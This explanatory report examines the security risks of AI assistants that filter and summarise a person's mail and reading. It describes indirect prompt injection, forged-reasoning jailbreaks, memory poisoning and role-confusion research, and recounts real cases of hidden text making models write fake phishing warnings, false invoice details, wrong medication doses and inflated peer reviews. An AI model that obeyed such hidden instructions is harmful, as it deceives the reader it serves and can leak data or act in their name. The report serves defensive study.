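# Security risks of a personal AI assistant that filters what its user reads

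## What does it mean to let an AI assistant choose what you read?

An AI reading assistant is software that uses a large language model to decide for one person which messages, articles and posts deserve attention. A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from enormous amounts of text and produces new text in response to the text it receives. In this report, "the reader" is the person who hands over the filtering, and "the assistant" is the model together with the software, memory and accounts it works through. An "item" is any one message, article, post or page that reaches the assistant, and the "provider" is the company that runs the model or the assistant.

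Software has done parts of this work for decades. Spam filters keep junk out of mailboxes, and recommender systems choose what appears in a social feed or an online shop. They rely mostly on signals such as word counts, the sender's reputation and other people's clicks. With a language model, readers can say what they want in ordinary words, and the software can sort items by what the text means.

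Some writers expect people to delegate far more. In *Our Personal AI Assistants Will Soon be Our Interfaces to the World* (2023), the security writer Miessler predicted that a personal assistant would become its owner's "primary filter for reality", and that marketers and propagandists would therefore aim their persuasion at the assistant. The essayist Gwern Branwen has proposed a similar "guardian angel". The mail products on sale in late 2026 are more modest, and most add a summary or a briefing beside the ordinary inbox.

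Suppose a reader receives 200 items a day, counting mail, newsletters, articles and posts. The assistant shows 12 and drops 188. The reader can judge the 12 directly, but knows only that the assistant rated the other 188 unimportant. Checking those would use up the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### The path of an item

Before any language model reads an item, a mail server or feed reader fetches it and ordinary code converts it to plain text. The plain text can differ from what a person would see on screen, because a formatted email or web page may contain words too small or too pale for a person to see, and the conversion may well keep them.

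Older sorting rules often apply next. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, a help page for the briefing view in Gmail, AI Inbox draws only on messages in the "Primary" tab. It leaves out spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, and it does not support attachments or encrypted mail. A system like that drops some of the 188 missing items before the language model is involved.

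The remaining items go into the context, which is all the text the model processes to produce its next output. The context also holds the developer's standing instructions, the reader's stated preferences, notes from earlier sessions and perhaps a few dozen other items. Role tags nominally separate these by labeling text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. But all the text still forms one sequence, and a stranger's newsletter may appear a few lines away from the reader's preferences.

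The model then scores the item. Its output may be a number, a label such as "high priority", or a selection of the few most important items in a batch. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, which announced AI Inbox in January 2026, lists some of the signals used to make that selection: the people a user emails often, the contacts list, and relationships inferred from message content. The first two come from the user's own conduct, but the third depends partly on words the sender chose, so every sender has a small influence on how their own messages are ranked.

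After scoring an item, the software shows it, shows a summary instead, or drops it. The item can also have lasting effects. The assistant may store something from it in memory, such as the fact that the reader's sister is moving house in May, and that note is then added to the context on later days. (Getting an assistant to store a false fact or preference is called memory poisoning.) The assistant may also act on the item, for example by drafting a reply or adding a calendar entry.

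### Five jobs

Selecting, ranking, summarising, screening for manipulation and acting are worth considering separately, because products have gone much further with some of these jobs than with others and a mistake in each harms the reader in a different way.

Selecting means deciding which items appear at all. Gmail's AI Inbox does this with two lists, one of suggested to-dos and one of topics to catch up on, and each entry links to its source. Mehta reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (2026) that it reached paying Workspace customers, the businesses and schools that use Google's office software, in October 2026. Owners of personal accounts still needed an AI subscription, and the feature worked only in English and in the United States. On 23 November, Touil reported in *Microsoft Today* (2026) that Microsoft had previewed a briefing in Outlook,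 its mail program, that draws on email, calendar and chats to highlight priorities. OpenAI's ChatGPT selects on request. Mangalam reported in *ChatGPT finally gets the iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins* (2026) that since late October users on every plan, including the free one, can have it search their Apple mail.

Ranking keeps every item and changes the order or the emphasis. Outlook's Prioritize My Inbox, for example, sorted mail into high, normal and low priority (Office Watch, *Outlook's Prioritize My Inbox Is Going Away*, 2026). Microsoft launched it in July 2025, began withdrawing it on 26 October 2026 and should finish by the end of March 2027. *Copilot Prioritize My Inbox Fades Away by March 2027* (Redmond, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it wants to "simplify the Outlook Copilot experience". Readers can ignore priority arrows and scroll through all their mail, but a briefing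 shows them only what the model picked, and they have to go somewhere else to find the rest. If the briefing replaces the arrows, Outlook users will have given the assistant slightly more control over what they read.

Summarising is probably the most widespread form of this filtering. People who read only the summary see the model's words instead of the sender's. According to Sood's *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (2026), Google made summaries of long Gmail conversations free in January 2026, starting in the United States, and extended them to more Workspace users in November. *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (Digital Matters, 2026), a marketing guide based on the vendors' help pages, reports that Apple Mail puts a short summary under each unread message by default on supported devices. Yahoo Mail offers summaries as a setting, and Outlook produces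 them on request.

Screening for manipulation is the least developed of the five. Mail services block spam and phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to extract passwords or money), but tools for detecting subtler persuasion are mostly still proposals. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, proposes software that would flag persuasive but misleading sentences, record how reliable each source has been, and trace claims to their origin.

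Assistants' ability to act for their users has changed most in the second half of 2026. Google's AI Inbox already offered buttons such as "Reply", and Google added draft replies that draw on several email threads at once, as Android Authority (2026) reported from the company's developer conference. OpenAI went further by letting Plus and Pro users set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, for example to summarise it or draft next steps (*ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 25 August). Actions that require approval wait until the user has reviewed them. The same update let ChatGPT carry out tasks on some websites where the user has signed in, and the session may stay open for later tasks. A month later, OpenAI introduced agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Google seems to be building something similar for Gmail, based on app code that Gangwar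 examined in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (2026). That version would wait for a human to confirm before it sent anything.

If an assistant runs whenever a message arrives, rather than only when the reader asks for a summary, anyone who can email the reader can start it at any time.

### Two designs for a fuller filter

Researchers have outlined assistants that would stand between the reader and everything else. In an early example, *iAgent*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) objected that recommender systems expose users directly to algorithms that serve the platform's commercial aims. They proposed a user-agent-platform arrangement, in which the shop or video site sends its list of recommendations to an agent that works for a single user, and the user sees only the agent's output.

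The agent has a parser, which turns the user's plain-language request into a description of what they currently want and can look things up with outside tools. A reranker then reorders the platform's list to fit that description. A fuller version adds a memory that learns from this one user's feedback, whereas a platform's model learns from all users at once and tends to suit the heaviest ones. That version beat the best earlier methods by an average of 16.6% across the usual measures of ranking quality. Xu and colleagues also inserted advertisements into the lists to see how well the agent pushed them down. This tests protection against a platform's commercial interests, but not against items written to fool the agent, which would be a harder test.

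Reordering a platform's list cannot add anything to it. If the platform offers ten new films, no reordering will produce an old one. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, September 2026) addresses this limit with an agent that opens the pages of promising items, collects further recommendations from them, and picks a final ten from the enlarged pool. In one test, the ten films had to include five from before 1990 and five from later. Sato's agent succeeded for 68% of 100 sampled users, while the platform's own list and iAgent succeeded for none. The comparison is slightly unfair because the test scored only which films were on the list, and a reranker like iAgent cannot change that. But exploring also increases the security risk, because the agent takes in text from more strangers than one that reorders a fixed list, even if, as in Sato's experiments, it receives only the names of the items on each page.

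Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described "rough research note" from January, goes further still with what it calls an aligned recommender system. The system would gather candidate items from many sources, paying for access where necessary, and rate each one on its content and on other people's reviews. It would also model what the reader endorses on reflection, rather than what they click on. It would build this model from ratings the reader gives days after reading something, what they turn to unprompted, the moments when they would rather have been doing something else, and an occasional interview. The reader could steer it with plain-language requests, such as for something light but not mindless. Two optional parts would let it recognise the reader's emotional state and share its reviews with a central system so that other people's assistants could learn from them.

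Forethought considers building such an assistant either as an add-on that filters existing platforms or as a new platform. Existing platforms might resist the add-on because it would reduce their advertising income. The note finds no single step too hard for current models, but says they might not be able to do the whole job reliably. It also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate their users. The main text does not discuss outside attackers, who would have much to target in this design. They might want to steal the record of a user's moods and regrets, and one corrupted assistant could influence many others through the shared pool of reviews.

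### Four terms

Prompt injection is text that a model is given to process but follows as instructions. It is called indirect when it arrives inside something the assistant reads. For example, a gardening newsletter might contain an instruction for any AI summarising it to finish in rhyme, and an assistant that followed it would end the reader's morning summary with a couplet.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to break rules set by its developer or user. For example, a reader might tell the assistant never to reveal how films end, and a friend might then send a message, written as a quiz, that gets the assistant to reveal an ending anyway.

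A hijacked assistant pursues an outsider's goal instead of the reader's. For example, the secretary of a village chess club wants more members, and for a week the assistant puts the club's notices above everything the reader asked for.

Man-in-the-middle interference occurs when someone positioned along the path between source, assistant, model and reader reads or alters what passes between them. For example, a flatmate who controls the household's internet connection might replace the weather forecast with a false one.

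Prompt injection and jailbreaks are kinds of input, while hijacking is a condition of the assistant that such input may cause. The injection in the rhyming newsletter worked, but it did not hijack the assistant, which kept serving its reader. Injection is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it filters in the same stream of text.

### What counts as a security failure

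The assistant can harm the reader in four ways. It may tell them something false, such as the wrong deadline in a summary of the bank's letter. It may filter out something they need to know, such as a notice that the school is closed tomorrow. It may leak private data to an outsider, which security researchers call exfiltration. Or it may act in the reader's name, accepting an invitation or sending a reply that the reader never wanted.

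The first two require only a filter. The last two depend on what else the assistant can access, so products that can take actions change the risks considerably. Omission is the hardest of the four to notice, because a missing item leaves nothing on the screen to question. A reader can catch a false statement that contradicts something they already know, and an unwanted reply tends to prompt an answer from someone.

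None of these outcomes proves an attack, because assistants also make mistakes without being attacked. In Android Authority's *I thought I'd hate Gmail's new AI Inbox, but it's surprisingly great* (2026), the reviewer was pleased that the feature picked out a parking warning from an email with a vague subject line, but noticed that when two partners received identical emails, it sometimes highlighted them for only one. The reviewer concluded that AI Inbox probably filtered out too much. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, examines a more specific fault called over-association, in which a reader says they dislike anxiety-inducing marketing and the filter also blocks harmless educational material on related subjects. The paper's redesigned filter cut such false alarms by 74.3% on 473 deliberately confusing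 samples, but this result doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in an ordinary feed.

If one in fifty of the items the assistant drops were dropped by mistake, the reader in the example would lose nearly four wanted items a day, even without an attacker. If an attacker suppressed one more, that loss could pass for another mistake.

Unlike honest error, which is random, ordinary bias consistently leans in one direction. A filter that favours frequent correspondents, for example, will tend to rank a first letter from a stranger low, even though nobody planned it. Any such fault becomes a security failure when a person or organisation causes the assistant to depart from the reader's wishes, for its own ends and without the reader's agreement. This is hardest to judge when the organisation is the assistant's provider. A ranking that favours the provider's own services may be a deliberate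 choice or a side effect of how engineers built it, and the reader can't tell which.

### Where an attacker can stand

| Position | What this party can touch | In the 200-item example |
|---|---|---|
| Author of an item | The text of that item | Writes one of the 200 so that it gets into the 12 |
| Someone on the path | Whatever crosses that stretch of the connection | Removes an item before the assistant receives it, or alters the list of 12 afterwards |
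| Supplier of a software component | Everything that passes through the component | Ships a mail connector that copies all 200 to an outsider |
| Provider | The model, its standing instructions, the stored memory and the logs | Adjusts the scoring so that criticism of the provider lands in the 188 |
| Reader | Their own requests, settings and pasted text | Talks the assistant out of a rule, such as a ban on gambling offers |

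An item's author has the least access of anyone in the table, but that position is by far the easiest to obtain. Anyone who knows the reader's address can place text in front of the model without breaking into anything, whereas someone on the path must first get into a network or an account, and a supplier must first get a component adopted. Authors can also plant false or one-sided material where the assistant will find it. This is called source poisoning, and because the material need not contain any instructions, it looks like any other article to the assistant.

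The assistant's provider already has the access that others would have to gain by an attack, so a dishonest provider, or one under pressure from a government or an advertiser, can misuse that access without one. Law, competition and the provider's reputation give the reader most of their protection against this.

The positions can also combine. An author's message may do no harm until a supplier's flawed component handles it, and neither party needs to know the other exists.

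The table includes readers because they make rules for themselves and then change their minds. Someone who banned gambling offers in January may argue with the assistant to see them late one night in March. Readers can also let an attack in accidentally. If they copy a clever-looking request from a web page and paste it into the chat, they give a stranger's words the same authority as their own instructions.

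## Why do language models obey text they were only asked to read?

The software passes an email to the model as material to sort or summarise. Models sometimes carry out the instructions in it, even though the email, unlike text that a reader pastes into the chat, does not arrive as part of the reader's own request.

### One stream of text

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this sequence to work from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, compare the separate turns of a chat on screen with the single string of text that the model receives. The string contains the instructions, the items, and the model's own earlier answers and reasoning.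 If someone deletes an exchange from the string, the model has no record of it.

Only role tags formally distinguish the reader's request from a stranger's email in that string. These tags began as a workaround. In 2020, a model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?", so people typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" to show that an answer should follow. With ChatGPT in 2022, those labels became tags that the provider's software inserts. Developers later added a tag for outside material, such as web pages and mail, and another for the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Each tag came to imply a level of authority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, the model should treat outside material as information, not instructions, and it should trust its own reasoning and act on it.

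Outsiders generally can't forge the tags. If someone types the same characters into a message, the provider's software can break them up so that the model receives ordinary text. But a tag is only one piece of evidence the model uses to interpret the text that follows. Models learn from examples how much weight to give that evidence, and nothing in their design prevents them from obeying text tagged as outside material.

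### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this kind of problem a "confused deputy", after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

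The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate the company's permission from the user's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines a file's name with permission to use it. With capabilities, a user who wants output in a certain file must give the compiler their own permission to write there. The user in the story had no such permission for the billing file, so the compiler could not have written to it for them.

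An AI assistant is the same kind of deputy. It has the reader's permission to open the mailbox, and a stranger's text influences how it uses that permission. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect version. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposed training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in outside material.

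This kind of training helped less than its name suggests. When several studies moved instructions from one role to another, the output often stayed the same. This may be because the model misidentifies where the text came from, or because it identifies the source correctly and obeys anyway.

### Text that sounds like the user

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, ICML 2026) looks inside the models to try to find out which explanation is right. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that encodes the information computed about the token so far. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a token's role from those numbers.

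The researchers trained the probe on 250 passages of web text that belonged to no conversation, putting each passage inside every tag in turn: system (the developer's instructions), user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could tell them apart only by the tag's effect on the model's internal numbers. Ordinary conversations would have been poor training material because user text is mostly questions and requests, and a probe could learn to recognise those instead of the tag's effect. From the list of internal numbers for a token, *h*, the trained probe gives a probability for each role. The token's "Userness" is P(user | *h*), and its "CoTness" (from "chain of thought", the usual term for written reasoning) is P(reasoning | *h*).

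They tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, and the user's text 3%. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probes had learned only the effect of tags. Finally, they put the whole conversation, including the reasoning, inside user tags. The reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and 2% for Userness. The style of the writing had the same internal effect as the tag, and when the two disagreed, the scores matched the style.

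A mail filter faces a slightly different conflict when text sounds like its user but a tag marks it as outside material. Ye and colleagues tested this with 200 conversations on four open models. The models still registered users' messages as user text when those messages were placed inside tool tags. The messages' Userness, a score for how strongly a model registers text as the user's, remained between 76% and 88%, while their score as tool output stayed below 20%.

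The position of text can also mislead a model. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context registered as the developer's instructions with or without the developer tag, while real developer instructions placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5%. The researchers did not test this on other models.

An experiment tested whether these readings were connected with behaviour. It added text to 313 harmful requests from a standard test. The text imitated the model's own reasoning, which is a trusted role, and concluded that the request was permissible. Six OpenAI models that had refused nearly all the plain requests complied with about 60% of them with the added text. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose, keeping the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged reasoning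 had registered as reasoning more strongly than the model's real reasoning (79% against 68%), while the rewritten versions scored 29%.

That experiment tested a jailbreak. To test indirect injection, the researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise web pages that hid a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same and varied only how the surrounding text labelled it. Some of the 212 variations attributed the command to the user and others to a tool or the assistant, while a control group gave no source. Labels that named the user made up 24% of the variations but all of the top 5% for Userness, so a plain claim that anyone could type was enough to shift how the model internally represented the command's source. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent followed the command 2% of the time when its Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest.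 Userness still predicted whether the attack succeeded after the researchers controlled for which source the label named.

Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injection either by recognising that the text comes from a source with no authority or by recognising a kind of attack it met in training. They conclude that current models rely on the second, which would explain why models do well on fixed tests but fail against people who keep rephrasing. Their probes covered only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. In a plain-language account of the work, they add that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning, but seem to do so by treating anything that reads like reasoning as suspect, including their own. They infer this from the models' behaviour, because outsiders can't run probes on closed models.

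### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

Both sides of this dispute accept that changing the style of an attack changes its success, but they disagree about why. Ye and colleagues hold that style makes the model misjudge who is speaking, and that this misjudgement makes it obey. In a June 2026 blog post, Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), suggested that style might produce obedience by some other route and also shift the probe's reading. In that case, the reading could help predict whether the model will obey, but changing it would not prevent obedience.

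Mogford rebuilt the experiments around gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card, and the main results went in the same direction as the originals. The next test used steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers along the direction that the probe reads, without changing the text. Steering changed the CoTness score, but the attack success rate did not change accordingly. At the same CoTness of about 0.93, attacks in plain prose succeeded 25% of the time and attacks in the reasoning style 75%.

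Mogford took this result as evidence that role confusion accompanies successful attacks without causing them, but withdrew the claim after running a control. The control steered along the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should change the success rate if steering can change it at all. The rate barely changed, so the method was too weak to show whether role confusion helps cause attacks to succeed.

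In a stronger test, Mogford replaced the model's internal numbers for the styled text with those for the plain version. The attacks' success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. Two other findings still somewhat support Mogford's view. About 95% of the internal difference between styled and plain text lay outside the directions that the probes measured, and among attacks written in the same style, the probe no longer predicted which would succeed. Both findings are weak evidence because they come from 16 harmful questions and one model.

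One of the original paper's authors replied under the post, agreeing that the probe measures the model's sense of role after the fact and that the team's own early steering results had not held up either. The causal claim rests mainly on the 212 labels. The command was identical every time and the probe's reading came before the model wrote anything, so obedience can't have caused the reading. A hidden common cause would have to respond to both genuine tags and false claims about the source, and also affect obedience. The author thinks anything that did all that would be the model's sense of role. The author conceded that the forged-reasoning experiment is harder to interpret, because rewriting a text changes many things at once.

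This argument is good, but it assumes that a label affects obedience only by changing who seems to be speaking. A label might also make the command stand out from the page around it, or make it look more or less like the attacks the model learned to refuse. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep every word and tag fixed, change only the model's internal representation of role, and see whether obedience changed. The method would have to be strong enough to change obedience in at least one direction, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction would have to leave obedience unchanged.

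Two later papers come close to that experiment, with mixed results. In *CounterSteer*, a Microsoft paper, Russinovich (2026) steered models while they processed tool results that contained injections. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along the line between "user" and "tool" alone changed how often attacks succeeded. Similar steering had no such effect on Qwen3-30B, but steering along a different direction did. Russinovich had found that direction by comparing cases in which the model followed an injection with cases in which it did not. Role confusion therefore looks like part of the cause in gpt-oss-20b but a side effect in Qwen3-30B.

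*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller and older models. Probes could usually identify a sentence's role, as a request to carry out or material to summarise, even when the punctuation was deliberately misleading. So these models encoded the distinction, at least when nobody was attacking them. In a simple choice between two tools, swapping the role component in later layers of Qwen-2.5-7B flipped up to 98% of decisions, while swapping it in earlier layers flipped none. In simulated office tasks with injected messages, however, editing along the same role direction left attack success near its starting rate of 34.6%. Editing along a direction learned from successful and failed attacks in that setting reduced it to 21.2%.

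Ye and colleagues have shown that attacks succeed more often when the text sounds like it comes from a trusted role, and that a probe can often detect that an attack is working before the model answers. They have not shown that correcting which role the model assigns to the text would stop it from obeying. On present evidence, this correction would probably help with some models and do little for others.

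### Why the database remedy does not carry over

When programmers first encounter prompt injection, they often compare it to SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates back to the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in what a visitor typed into a field such as a search box, a visitor who types SQL there may get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats that text as a value to store or look up, even if it is a valid command.

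In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls comparing the two attacks dangerous because language models don't separate commands from data as databases do. A model processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token. In one of the post's examples, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application. The model has to process the CV's words to score it, and it processes them the same way as the recruiter's request.

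Role tags resemble parameterised queries in that the provider adds them by a route outsiders can't normally use. But a database's code enforces the division between instructions and data every time, whereas a model has only a learned tendency to respect it. Marking the outside text more clearly can strengthen that tendency but doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow it.

David C prefers Hardy's comparison but adds that a language model is "inherently confusable", whereas an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, as capabilities would have repaired the compiler. David C therefore advises developers to limit what a fooled model can do, and to reconsider using one at all if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. The post also warns that AI products could repeat the history of websites, which suffered about a decade of break-ins before safer defaults made SQL injection rare. Its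 forecast that prompt injection may never be fully cured applies to models as they are built now, and several research groups are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself.

### When reading strangers' text is the job

Nearly all of the 200 items that reach the reader's assistant each day come from someone else, and the model has to process them before any person sees them. By contrast, a model that drafts letters from its owner's notes may never process text from strangers.

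The assistant also can't disregard all instructions, because ordinary mail is full of them. A school asks for a form back by Friday, and a dentist asks for a reply to confirm Tuesday's appointment. Gmail's AI Inbox exists partly to turn such messages into a list of suggested to-dos. The assistant has to understand each request, judge whether it matters to the reader, and report it accurately without carrying it out. Yu and colleagues give the example of an email that asks for a database to be deleted when the user has asked only for a summary. The assistant can't tell from the wording alone whether to act, because the same sentence would be a legitimate order if it came from the user.

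Users make this harder when they delegate. Someone who tells the assistant to deal with whatever the accountant asks for has given authority to messages not yet written. Russinovich treats such cases as a separate class, which steering is not meant to stop. In one set of tests on gpt-oss-20b, every attack that got past the defence involved a task in which the user had told the model to act on instructions in outside text. The model was following the user's request in those cases, not confusing roles, and it needed a way to check whether the particular message deserved the user's trust.

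Making a model less responsive to outside text also has a drawback for a filter, which has to respond to what each item means. When Russinovich placed ordinary test questions inside the steered text, gpt-oss-20b did as well as before on mathematical word problems, but its score on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points. A filter weakened in that way might resist more injections but sort legitimate mail less accurately.

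Even a model that separated commands from data perfectly would have to let senders influence it. If the school writes that a notice is urgent, the assistant should probably move it up the list. If a shop tells the assistant to put its message first, that is an injection the assistant should ignore. But the shop can also write that its offer is urgent, which contains no command and may still get the message into the 12.

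## What can instructions hidden in a message or web page make the assistant do?

A hidden instruction can cause anything from harmless extra work to theft, depending on what the assistant is able to do. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes the mildest published case, which harmed nobody. Howard gave a five-question algebra quiz to two assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem that software could extract but that did not appear on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document, but they solved the sixth problem anyway. Their algebra was correct, but someone looking at the page would not have known that the file contained an extra task.

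### False summaries

In July 2025, 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, published Marco Figueroa's method for putting false warnings into Gmail's AI summaries. According to IT Brew's *In summary, researcher demos prompt injection attack on Gemini* (2025), the method used an email containing text that the recipient could not see. When the recipient asked for a summary, Google's Gemini model followed the hidden instructions and added a warning with a phone number for fake technical support.

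The warning appeared in Google's summary, so most people would have had no reason to doubt it. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reported that the attack worked despite existing protections, and that Google had seen no sign of anyone using it against real users. Google was still adding protections at the time.

The problem also affected Microsoft's Copilot. In March 2026, the security company Permiso got it to include similar alerts in its email summaries, as Underhill reported in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (2026). By October, real phishing emails contained hidden instructions too, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026).

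These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how reliably it worked. In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a small measured test by Gibney, *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. Gibney built an Outlook summariser around Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and sent it two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One also contained 472 hidden characters, nearly half of what reached the model.

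Gibney decided in advance which four facts to check in each summary. All ten summaries of the ordinary email were right on all four. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and an invoice amount more than five times the real one, and left out a name and a deadline that were in the visible text. The hidden text included an instruction not to mention it, and none of these summaries mentioned any contradiction.

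Gibney's ten successes in ten runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test used one message, one model and the setting that makes output most repeatable, so the runs were close to one run repeated. Gibney also deliberately left out every recommended safeguard and did not target a commercial product, so no company had a flaw to fix. Anyone who opened the altered email would have seen the correct amount, but people use summaries to avoid opening emails. In September, Forcepoint obtained false summaries without hidden text, as Ahmed reported in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (2026).

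Hidden instructions can also make an assistant show false information while its user is on a trustworthy website. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* describes a test by the security company Cato Networks on AI browsers, web browsers with an assistant that can read pages and act on them. Cato hid instructions in the link to a genuine pharmaceutical site, and the assistants displayed wrong medication doses. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Comet were all vulnerable. The site's owner was not at fault and could not have seen the attack, because browsers don't send the site the part of the link that contained the instructions.

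### Rankings and verdicts

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to research apartments. One listing contains an instruction to pick it regardless of what the user wants, and the assistant recommends it. Something similar has actually happened in scientific publishing, and it is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment in letting AI read on people's behalf.

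Machine-learning conferences choose papers by peer review, in which several researchers score each submission and list its strengths and weaknesses. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. Some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over half of researchers said they used AI tools in peer review, often against the rules.

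A reviewer who does this is in the same position as the reader in this report, and the paper's author is like a sender who badly wants a high rank. This happened outside the laboratory. The authors had careers at stake, and many of them knew how language models work.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers with lead authors from 14 institutions (Schneier, *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*). Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, then found 18 such papers on arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work, often before formal review. Ten contained only an instruction to give a positive review, three contained only an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained instructions that dictated most of the review, including some harmless weaknesses to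 list. Several papers used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the idea from one another.

One author planned to withdraw their paper. Another defended the hidden instruction as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin replies that an instruction that did not benefit the author, such as one to review a different paper, would work equally well as a trap. All the instructions Lin found favoured the author, which makes the defence hard to believe.

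Lin's count is a minimum, because authors could include hidden instructions in the version for reviewers and delete them before posting the paper publicly. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) searched the source files of 2.7 million arXiv papers for leftover instructions. In nine papers, the authors had disabled the instructions but not deleted them, so they may have been active during review.

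### How far the scores moved

An early test suggested that the instructions might not work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one of the real ones on a language model, which ignored the request to leave out negatives. The model rated the paper very highly with or without the hidden text, so the test did not show that the instruction had any effect.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found the same leniency on a larger scale, but still measured the effect of hidden instructions. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024, another large conference, under three conditions: with nothing added to the paper, with a short note added in its favour, and with a short note added against it. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of papers that received an acceptance-level score.

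| Model | No note | Favourable note | Hostile note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Most of the models accepted nearly every paper even without a hidden note, whereas human reviewers gave acceptance-level scores 43% of the time. The favourable note could therefore raise these models' acceptance rates only slightly. The hostile note had a clearer effect, taking three of them from accepting most papers to accepting none.

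The three models that barely reacted to the notes also filled in the review form badly. For DeepSeek-R1, which looks immune, 70% of the ratings were numbers that did not exist on the form. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. If so, a model can fail to obey an attacker simply because it is bad at following instructions, which would also make it a poor assistant.

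Keuper placed the notes directly in the text that the models received. In a separate check, invisible text in a PDF reached the model in ChatGPT's web service but not in Gemini's, which seemed to read each page as an image. So the ordinary code that converts an item to text can determine whether an attack reaches the model.

Li and colleagues hid an instruction in the files of 898 papers and tested 12 models on them. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many rose to 8 or more, which they treated as acceptance level. With Gemini 3 Flash, between 63% and 69% of these papers did, depending on the conference. With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the share never exceeded 5%, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it stayed below 8%. These are shares of papers, not of repeated attempts on the same paper.

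A model's resistance could vary widely between settings. With GPT-4o-mini, the same instruction raised the scores of 94% of the low-scoring papers from NeurIPS 2022 but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction mattered more than where it appeared or how often. GPT-5.4's low figure is encouraging, but Li and colleagues tested only one instruction, and a motivated author could try several.

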